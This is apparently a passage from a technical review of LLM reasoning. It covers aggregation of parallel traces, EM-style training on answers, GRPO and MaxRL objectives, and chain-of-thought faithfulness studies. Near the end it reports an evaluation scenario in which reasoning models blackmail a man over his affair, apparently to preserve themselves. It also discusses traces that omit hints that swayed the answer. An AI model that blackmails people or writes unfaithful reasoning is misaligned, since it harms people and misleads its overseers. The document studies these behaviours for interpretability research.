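| Aggregation only, on stored traces | 19.7 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Both, each trace rewarded for its own answer | 24.9 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
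| ParaGator | 26.2 | 37.2 | 34.0 |

(The paper gives ParaGator's average pass@4 as 33.2, but its four scores average 37.2.) Without training, aggregation made this model worse. ParaGator did best overall, but it beat training on aggregation alone by only 2.5 points. A stronger starting model did slightly better on scientific problems when each trace was rewarded for its own answer (58.7% against 58.1%).

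The model trained only on aggregation also exceeded its initial pass@4, by four points, so the limit observed in untrained models doesn't always hold. But after three rounds an answer can draw on more than four initial traces, so this gain doesn't prove that the model produced right answers from wrong ones.

SPIRAL goes further by giving the initial traces no reward for being right. The model writes a pool of traces, the program draws several sets from the pool, and the model writes aggregated answers for each set. A trace's credit depends on how often the sets that contain it lead to a right answer. A failed attempt with a useful partial result can therefore earn credit, while under ParaGator's reward it can do so only if another trace in its group is right. Hamid and colleagues compared SPIRAL with standard reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using equal training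 computation. They report up to 11 times better scaling efficiency in pass@k and up to 15% higher performance with parallel traces and aggregation.

In Parason, the model itself marks parts of its trace as parallel. Software runs these branches separately, and the main trace then continues with all their results. Zhang and colleagues distinguish *subtasks*, which are all needed for the answer, from *trials*, which test competing ideas. Splitting the room swaps creates subtasks, while the 24 puzzle mostly needs trials. On 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, trials made up 65.5% of the parallelisable steps in DeepSeek-V4's reasoning.

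The training reward puts correctness first and adds bonuses for parallel work. With the strongest bonus for trials, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 82.2% before reinforcement learning. The paper also reports a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path through the branches. On three of the benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised this ratio from 1.27 to 1.71 even though the longest path grew from 14,100 to 15,700 tokens, because the model wrote about 50% more in total. Running the branches in parallel did save time on the hardest AIME problems, taking 487 seconds instead of 716.

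### Learning from eight wrong attempts

Reading many traces requires a long prompt, and models don't always use long prompts well. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training on the traces when the model is asked a question. Their method, *TTT-Consolidate*, adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. A few training steps on the traces update these weights, and the model then answers from the question alone. The researchers learn the weights' starting values beforehand from problems with known solutions, so that the updates lead to better answers.

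They tested TTT-Consolidate with eight traces per problem from several other models. In the hardest condition, all eight traces had wrong answers, so voting scored zero. A 4-billion-parameter model using TTT-Consolidate averaged about 41% over ten benchmarks. The same model without special training averaged about 20% when it read the eight traces in its prompt and reasoned about them. So a model can find the right answer when given only wrong ones, contrary to what Aggarwal and colleagues concluded.

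The wrong traces may contribute little, however, since a model can ignore them and solve the problem itself. Using a single 16,000-token trace on its own, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored about five points higher than TTT-Consolidate did in this condition. Other results suggest that the traces contribute something. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose from 15.2% with two wrong traces to 26.5% with 16. Training on eight traces together scored 10.3 points higher than training on each separately and then voting.

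When at most three of the eight traces were right, TTT-Consolidate beat the single long trace by 7 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger. In a compute-matched test with the smaller model, it scored 35.4%, while voting over 18 traces scored 22.6% with 1.5 times as much computation. That test used only problems on which at most three of eight traces were right, so it understates how well voting would do on ordinary questions.

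### Parallel thinking in commercial systems

Google's Deep Think mode is the clearest commercial example of parallel reasoning. Gu and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, describe the Gemini 2.5 version as generating several independent thinking traces and then giving a single solution. They don't specify how many traces it writes or how it combines them. Wu and colleagues trained their method on solutions from the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, but one can't tell from those solutions how the model produced them.

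Commercial developers usually hide the full traces, so Zhang and colleagues had to count trials and subtasks in summaries of the reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In these summaries, trials made up 76.1% of GPT-5.5's parallelisable steps on Humanity's Last Exam. Those steps could run in parallel, but the count doesn't show whether OpenAI runs them that way.

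## Training on answers when the reasoning is not given

Voting and search depend on the traces a model already tends to write. Training can change which traces those are, but most of the available problems come with only an answer, because worked solutions are expensive to produce. Phan and colleagues therefore train a model to raise log p(y|x), averaged over the training questions, where p(y|x) is the marginal probability of the right answer y to question x. This marginal sums over all possible traces z, so the training data don't need to include any.

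### An average over successful traces

Training moves the parameters in small steps along the *gradient*, written ∇, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. For a logarithm, ∇ log f = ∇f / f, so ∇f = f ∇ log f. Suppose the trace settles the answer, so that p(y|x,z) is always 0 or 1. Applying the rule in both directions gives

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z p(y \mid x,z)\,\nabla p(z \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \sum_z \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,z)}{p(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x,y)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)$$

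The fraction before the last step is the posterior, by Bayes' rule. The change that makes the right answer more likely is therefore an average of the changes that make each trace more likely, weighted by the posterior. Traces that miss the answer have a posterior probability of 0, so they don't contribute to the average. If the likelihood also depends on the parameters, the average includes ∇ log p(y|x,z) too.

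For 17 × 24, suppose each of the three traces has one adjustable score, and the usual exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each score is then the trace's posterior minus its prior:

| Trace | Answer | Prior | Posterior given 408 | Gradient | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 0.35 | 0.58 | +0.23 | 0.44 |
| B | 408 | 0.25 | 0.42 | +0.17 | 0.29 |
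| C | 398 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.27 |

This step raises the probability of 408 from 0.60 to 0.73. Trace C has no term in the average, but it becomes less likely because the three probabilities must add up to 1. A real model has no separate score for each trace. It uses the same parameters for all questions, so a step on this question also changes the traces it writes for others.

### Expectation-maximisation and the lower bound

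*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) is a standard method for fitting models with latent variables. The E-step finds the posterior over traces under the current parameters. The M-step holds that posterior fixed and adjusts the parameters to make traces drawn from it as likely as possible. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each trace, one round would leave it writing A 58% of the time, B 42% of the time and C never. In a language model, the M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on sampled traces, which moves the model only part of the way to the posterior. If the M-step takes only one small step before the next E-step, EM amounts to following the gradient above.

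Exact EM never lowers log p(y|x). This follows from an inequality that holds for any distribution q over traces:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x,z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two sides differ by KL(q ‖ p(z|x,y)). The E-step closes this gap by setting q to the posterior p(z|x,y). The M-step then raises the bound, and log p(y|x) must rise at least as much.

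In the example, log 0.60 is −0.51. If q is the posterior, the bound is also −0.51. If q always picks trace A, the bound is log 0.35 = −1.05, which is looser but still usable. If q is the prior, the divergence from the prior is 0, but the first term contains 0.40 × log 0, so the bound is minus infinity. The bound stays at minus infinity as long as C has any probability, however likely A and B become, so it cannot guide training.

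In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless sample traces from the prior, so that they don't have to train a separate q. They score each trace by the probability the model gives the reference answer after it, which is small after a bad trace but not exactly 0. If 408 had a probability of 0.0001 after trace C, the bound would be −3.7. They tighten the bound by sampling several traces and averaging the likelihoods before taking the logarithm. With four traces, it rises to −0.79. If the probability after C were exactly 0, the bound would still be minus infinity, because all four traces are C 2.6% of the time.

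Tang and colleagues found this method about as effective as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It needs no program to check answers, so it can also be used to train models on written proofs. Models trained this way assigned the reference proofs a higher likelihood than directly fine-tuned models did.

### STaR, TRICE and learned samplers

*STaR* ("self-taught reasoner"), introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is a rough version of EM. The model writes one trace per question by greedy decoding, and STaR keeps the traces that end in the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the right answer and tries again to write the reasoning. STaR then fine-tunes the model on the collected traces and repeats the cycle. But one greedy trace approximates the posterior poorly. If the greedy trace for 17 × 24 is C, STaR can't find A or B without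 showing the model the answer, even though 60% of sampled traces would reach it.

*TRICE*, by Phan and colleagues, stores one trace for each question. The model may have seen the answer when it wrote the first one. In each round, the model writes a new trace from the question alone, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored traces that reach the right answer. This is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which power sampling also uses, and over many rounds the stored trace approaches a sample from the posterior.

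For a question the model solves 1% of the time, replacing the stored trace takes 100 rounds on average. Until then, the stored trace keeps the question in training, but it introduces some bias because the model may have changed since it wrote that trace. The full version of TRICE also learns from wrong attempts. It subtracts a multiple of the fresh trace's gradient to reduce noise, and because that gradient is 0 on average, the expected direction of the update doesn't change.

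The researchers tested it on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a short series of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's own parameters fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, most of which had 150 training questions.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard, greedy | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote over 40 |
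|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no trace | 70.4 | 19.4 | – |
| Human-written reasoning | – | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without wrong attempts | 67.8 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

TRICE came first on BIG-Bench Hard, though only 2.4 points ahead of training without traces. On GSM8K, it scored three points below rejection sampling, which draws several fresh traces per question and trains on the correct ones. The paper's claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling therefore holds on only one of the two tests. STaR was clearly worse on both. It found a valid trace for 80% of the GSM8K training questions, against 99% for TRICE, and it tended to memorise the traces it had. Training on human-written reasoning also worked less well than training on the model's own successful traces. Phan and colleagues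 suggest that when a model imitates people's solutions, much of the training goes into learning their wording.

All of these methods except the hinted attempts require the model to find the answer by itself, which it rarely does on hard questions. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues for giving the model the answer when sampling traces. But a model that has the answer can state it without reasoning towards it. When Phan and colleagues trained a second model to write traces with the answer given, the traces sometimes shrank to nothing because the method's weights favoured short ones. With more careful tuning, the second model wrote almost the same text as the first until the end, then inserted the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the divergence between the two models was 0.61 before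 the final answer and 42.5 within it.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* tries to prevent this by training the answer-aware model on traces that the main model wrote without seeing the answer, weighted by how often they led to a correct answer. The main model then learns from the answer-aware model's traces, with more weight on those that it would itself be likely to write. The method computes the weights by averaging over tokens instead of multiplying over the whole trace, so they vary less but are slightly biased. Averaging should also remove much of the advantage of short traces.

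Hu and colleagues train a sampler to write each trace with probability proportional to p(z|x) × p(y|x,z), which is the posterior before rescaling. They use *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, a form of reinforcement learning that matches a distribution instead of maximising a reward. For 17 × 24, always writing A would get the maximum reward, but it wouldn't match the posterior. For new questions, the sampler is given only x, because y is unknown.

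They tested it on sums and differences with GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters, which could use a calculator for one operation at a time. They trained the model on 1,000 problems with answers and 50 with worked solutions. Each problem had three or four numbers.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt, no training | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
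| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO, a reward-maximising method | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Posterior sampler | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The low scores for PPO are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, because the reward here was the base model's own probability for the trace and answer. PPO found nonsense traces that scored highly even though they didn't call the calculator properly.

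The sampler was also tested on classifying sentences from film reviews as subjective or not. With ten labelled examples, it reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for direct fine-tuning. Adding an M-step, which also trained the answering model on the sampled traces, raised accuracy to 75.2%. With 50 examples, direct fine-tuning did as well as either method.

### How much a hard problem counts

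Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the expected reward, which is p(y|x) itself. By the rule for logarithms,

$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

Training on expected reward therefore uses the same average over successful traces, multiplied by the model's chance of success. A problem the model solves 50% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time, whereas log loss (training on log p(y|x)) gives the two equal weight.

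Suppose a model writes 100 traces for each of two problems and gets 50 right on the first and 1 right on the second. Training on the pool of 51 right traces gives the first problem 50 times the weight of the second, as expected reward does. Averaging over the right traces within each problem first gives the two problems equal weight, as log loss does.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a method called *MaxRL*, which divides the sum over right traces by the number of right traces instead of by the number sampled. With N traces per problem it doesn't quite reach log loss, because a problem with no right trace contributes nothing. Its expected gradient is that of

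$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

With N = 1 this is expected reward, and as N grows it approaches log loss.

*GRPO*, the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of traces for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, that standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On hard problems, dividing by it places GRPO's objective between expected reward and log loss. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximises something close to arcsin √p. The table gives the weight each method puts on ∇ log p.

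| Method | Weight | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| GRPO, large groups | √(p/(1 − p)) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.95 |
| MaxRL, 16 traces | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log loss | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GRPO gives ∇ log p a weight of almost 10 at 99% accuracy, but ∇ log p shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, so easy problems don't necessarily dominate. If a single score separates right traces from wrong ones, GRPO changes that score by the same amount at 1% accuracy as at 99%.

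Log loss has a drawback too, because it gives a problem with a wrong answer key as much weight as a sound one, even though the model will rarely produce the listed answer. Equal weights also take many samples to achieve, since a problem with a 1% success rate yields no right trace in 85% of groups of 16. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps MaxRL's total number of traces but divides them unevenly among problems, so that the effective weights are more nearly equal. On mazes and mathematics, this solved more problems within several attempts than MaxRL did.

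### Reinforcement learning as expectation-maximisation

Several papers from 2025 derive reinforcement learning on reasoning as a form of EM. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts from log loss. In the E-step, the model samples traces and a checker keeps the correct ones. The M-step fine-tunes the model on them. Sampling the same number of traces for every question fills the training set with easy questions, so the paper's method sets the number for each question based on its success rate and the size of its gradients. This method converged two to four times as fast as uniform sampling.

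Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, averages p over the questions and then takes the logarithm, whereas Yao and colleagues average log p. Xu's gradient is the expected-reward gradient divided by the same number for every question, so the ratio of 50 to 1 remains. Two methods called EM can therefore treat hard problems differently.

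Exact EM on Xu's objective never lowers the expected reward, but the practical algorithm rescales the rewards and only approximates both EM steps. On harder MATH problems, the practical algorithm did about as well as GRPO. It scored 74.2% against GRPO's 73.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 80.8% against 81.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Whether training makes new solutions reachable

If reinforcement learning moves a model from its prior towards its posterior, it may only raise the probability of text the model could already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook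 them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

A hypothetical example shows how the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross. The base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its traces. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems similarly rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

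Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 of these problems, and for five of six of the hardest AIME problems. The trained model's lower variety doesn't fully explain the gap between the models, since raising its temperature to match the base model's randomness didn't close it. The trained model's traces were also about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical ones, but this test covered only two AIME problems.

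*Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's traces, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's traces outperformed its base model at every k tested. This fits the latent-variable account, because the traces came from another model's distribution. Karan and Du's power sampling also supports Yue and colleagues, because it nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH without any training.

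*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports this kind of training with a theorem about GRPO. Rewarding only the answer makes sound reasoning more likely, provided that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Suppose trace C reaches 408 by luck one time in ten, and the average reward is 0.64. Sound traces get 1, which is 0.36 above average, while C gets 0.1 on average, which is 0.54 below. Training therefore makes C less likely overall, even though it reinforces the individual samples of C that reach 408. This answers the worry that rewarding answers mostly teaches guessing. It is also consistent with Yue and colleagues, who say that training makes sound traces more likely.

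There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the base model sets a fixed limit. Under Bayes' rule, a trace with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, but a language model sampled at temperature 1 gives every possible text some probability. The practical limit is the number of attempts needed to find a solution. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, practice on easy ones could raise its chance of solving a hard one from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In practice, that would be a new ability, even though the model could already have produced the trace in principle.

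The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns the choice of objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems using GRPO and MaxRL, and tested them on four benchmarks. GRPO again lost coverage at large k. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one attempt and raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of the eight comparisons. In a smaller experiment with a 360-million-parameter model and up to 50 passes over GSM8K, GRPO lost much of its coverage, while MaxRL's stayed above the base model's for much of the training.

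Rewarding right answers therefore does not inevitably cause the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured. Some of that loss probably comes from giving hard problems too little weight, so that the model loses their rare solutions while it improves on easier problems. MaxRL's higher pass@k is weaker evidence that training adds new abilities, because the base model might still find the same solutions with more attempts. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

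## What a single trace shows about how the answer was reached

Someone who reads a question, a trace and an answer may conclude that the trace explains the answer. It may not, even if the model used the trace's tokens in computing the answer, so that different tokens could have led to a different one. The trace is also only one draw from the many the model could have written. To explain the answer, it must report what in fact determined it, a property that researchers call *faithfulness*. Some possible cases for 17 × 24 show how these properties come apart:

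| What the model does | Uses the trace | Could have written others | Trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies in writing and copies the result | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the same at temperature 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Settles on 408 at once, then writes out a multiplication | no | yes | no |
| Gets a note saying the answer is 398, and makes an error that leads there without mentioning the note | yes | yes | no |
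| Recalls 408 from training and writes that it remembers the result | no | yes | yes |

### Rationalisation as a draw from the posterior

People rationalise when they settle on a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards. A model does the equivalent if it computes its answer y first and then writes a trace z to fit it, in effect sampling z from something like the posterior p(z|x,y).

Suppose one model reasons about 17 × 24. It draws trace A, B or C with the prior probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, then copies the result. Another model settles on 408 with probability 0.60 or on 398 with probability 0.40 before writing anything, then draws a trace from the posterior. If it has settled on 408, it writes A 58% of the time and B 42% of the time. Overall, it writes A with probability 0.60 × 0.58 ≈ 0.35, B with 0.25 and C with 0.40, exactly like the model that reasons. Bayes' rule guarantees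 this match in general:

$$p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,z) = p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid x,y)$$

The left side describes a reasoner, which writes z and then derives y from it, and the right side describes a rationaliser, which picks y and then writes z to fit. If both models give every pair of z and y the same probability, nobody can tell them apart from their output, however many traces they collect. The false product in trace C, 3 × 24 = 82, doesn't identify the rationaliser either, because the reasoner writes it just as often.

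An experimenter can tell the reasoner from the rationaliser by changing the trace. If the experimenter replaces the 82 with 72 and lets the model finish, the reasoner subtracts 72 from 480 and answers 408. The rationaliser still answers 398, because its answer was already fixed.

Real models only approximate this posterior, but they can write reasoning to fit a given answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts for a set of reasoning problems contained the final answer. Models given the answer wrote seemingly coherent reasoning towards it, but they were poor at deducing the answer when given only a chain of reasoning. The paper suggests that much model reasoning may be rationalisation around a known or anticipated answer. However, the experiment is much better evidence that models can rationalise an answer they are given than that they rationalise when no answer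 is supplied.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early tests for reasoning written after the answer was already certain. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. In one test, they cut each trace after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from the part before the cut. In another, a different model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

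One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and chose the right option, 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the first model continued from there and got 6%. None of the options was 6%, and it chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns give the average chance that the answer changed, over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or added a mistake.

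| Benchmark | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with one | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its traces for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model can use a trace without benefiting from it. Smaller models often relied on their traces more than larger ones did. The figures are of historical interest, since the traces averaged only four sentences.

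These tests measure whether the model uses the trace, which is not quite the same as whether the trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the fact can still be accurate, like the report of a remembered answer in the first table. A model may also have worked through the same steps in its layers before writing them out. Conversely, an answer that changes with the trace might depend on something other than the meaning of the words. Lanham and colleagues checked for a code hidden in the phrasing by having a model paraphrase the traces. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording didn't seem to matter.

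Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because an experimenter can calculate what the answer should become after changing a number in the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write out long multiplication. They then replaced one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

For 8493 × 7, the trace starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The next digit comes from 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When researchers changed the carry from 2 to 4, the model computed 63 + 4 = 67 and arrived at 59,471 instead of 59,451. Following the written steps with the false carry gives exactly that answer, which is much stronger evidence that the model used the trace than a change in the answer alone would be.

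Other edits had no such effect. In 7967 × 1000, the model wrote out the multiplication by 1 digit by digit. Inserting a false carry changed the next digit, but the model still gave 7967 as the result of that multiplication, because it had taken a shortcut and copied the number. Such shortcuts were the most common reason that edits to multiplication traces did not change the result. A single trace can therefore contain both steps that produce the answer and steps that play no part in it.

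Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on traces that contained only numbers and symbols, without words such as "digit" and "carry". Accuracy was about the same or better, so the words that make the working easy to follow were evidently not necessary for accuracy.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Another common test puts a hint into the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B but its trace never mentions the professor, the trace counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, began by reproducing the usual result on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used the professor's opinion and two less conspicuous hints: an entry in the question's metadata and black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model, benchmark and hint, at least 80% of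 the traces that led to the hinted answer failed the test.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint, and it identified only 31% of the traces that the researchers themselves read as mentioning it. A trace also passes the test if it mentions a hint that had no real influence on the steps.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't report everything that influenced a computation spread over many layers. To see whether models could mention the hints at all, they sampled each question 128 times and used the pass@k formula to calculate the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 traces, that chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. With the less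 conspicuous hints, extra traces made little difference.

The 90% could come from traces that each mention the hint only 13% of the time, since 16 independent traces would then include at least one mention with a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. A person who read one trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The researchers take the flat curves for the other hints as evidence that models aren't faithful at random. But random mentions at a rate of 0.1% per trace would also give a nearly flat curve, reaching only 1.6% after 16 traces.

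Their better argument comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the influence that passes through the trace from the influence that bypasses it. Let z be a trace written without the hint and z_h one written with it, and let x_h be the question with the hint. If B is the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(B \mid x_h, z) - p(B \mid x, z)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(B \mid x, z_h) - p(B \mid x, z)$$

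Suppose the model answers B with probability 0.10 when the question has no hint and the trace was written without one. Adding the hint to the question while keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Pairing the question without the hint with a trace written when the hint was present gives 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The trace must then have carried some of the hint's influence, even if it never mentions the professor.

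With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three benchmarks. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, and usually smaller for the black squares. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the traces the model wrote with that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

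In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's influence sentence by sentence in a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

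The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually and rarely jumped at a single sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. They call this *nudged reasoning*, meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall, how to present them and whether to backtrack.

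Together, these results show that a trace that omits a hint isn't necessarily a story added after the decision. Its steps may have led to the answer, but a reader still doesn't learn that the model took those steps because of the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava would call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, but it is little more useful than an unfaithful one for checking whether the model defers to authority.

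### Why causal claims need many continuations

Traces vary randomly, so a different answer after one edit may be due to chance rather than the edit. Researchers can test this by sampling many continuations with the original sentence and many with a different one, then comparing the answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, with 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 traces. They used the same distillation of R1 and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

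In their measure, A is the answer when the original sentence S stays, and A′ is the answer when the model writes a sentence T with a different meaning in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\bigr)$$

A simpler method forces the model to answer immediately before and after a sentence, but this can miss sentences whose effect comes later. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose the model's next sentence is a plan to check the leading digit. If forced to answer right after that sentence, the model would still answer 20, so the sentence would seem useless. If the model can continue, that sentence may lead it to 19.

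The two methods ranked sentences differently. Forced answers made calculations look most important, while full continuations gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that retracted an earlier step. This fits the example, since a plan often determines which calculations follow. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Text after that point could hardly affect the result, so the last part of a trace can be just commentary on a settled answer.

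Even 100 continuations per sentence give only a rough estimate. If two sentences each lead to the same answer half the time, their measured rates will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every sentence in an average trace takes about 30 million tokens.

Replacing a sentence may also fail to remove its idea, because the idea can reappear later in the trace. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They applied this method to a test scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader of one trace would naturally take for the motive.

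In four reasoning models, these sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them barely changed what the models did. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly the same as when the chance of one of two outcomes moves from 50% to 53%. Sentences about planning the threat had a larger effect. This result covers only the written sentences, so a tendency towards self-preservation could still affect the model's internal vectors without the model stating it.

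The effect of editing a trace also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives to blackmail. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces, and others were sentences the model itself had produced when sampled repeatedly at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the outcome. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of them had no visible effect even on the next few words, compared with 11% of the model's own sentences. For some kinds of sentence, the model's own versions eliminated blackmail completely. Tests that insert text from elsewhere, including the mistakes in Lanham and colleagues' study, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its trace.

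### Mutual information between trace and answer

A user who wants to catch misbehaviour may not need a full explanation. It may be enough that the trace helps to predict what the model will do. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer, beyond what the question already reveals:

$$I(y;z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x,z)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

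In the 17 × 24 example, a trace that leads to 408 contributes log(1/0.60) = 0.51 and one that leads to 398 contributes log(1/0.40) = 0.92. Their weighted average, the mutual information, is 0.67. The model that settles on its answer first has the same mutual information, because it produces the same pairs of traces and answers. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish reasoning from rationalisation. It can also be zero for a model that reasons perfectly. If every trace leads to 408, the answer is predictable from the question alone, so the trace adds no information about it, even if the model needs the trace to reach it.

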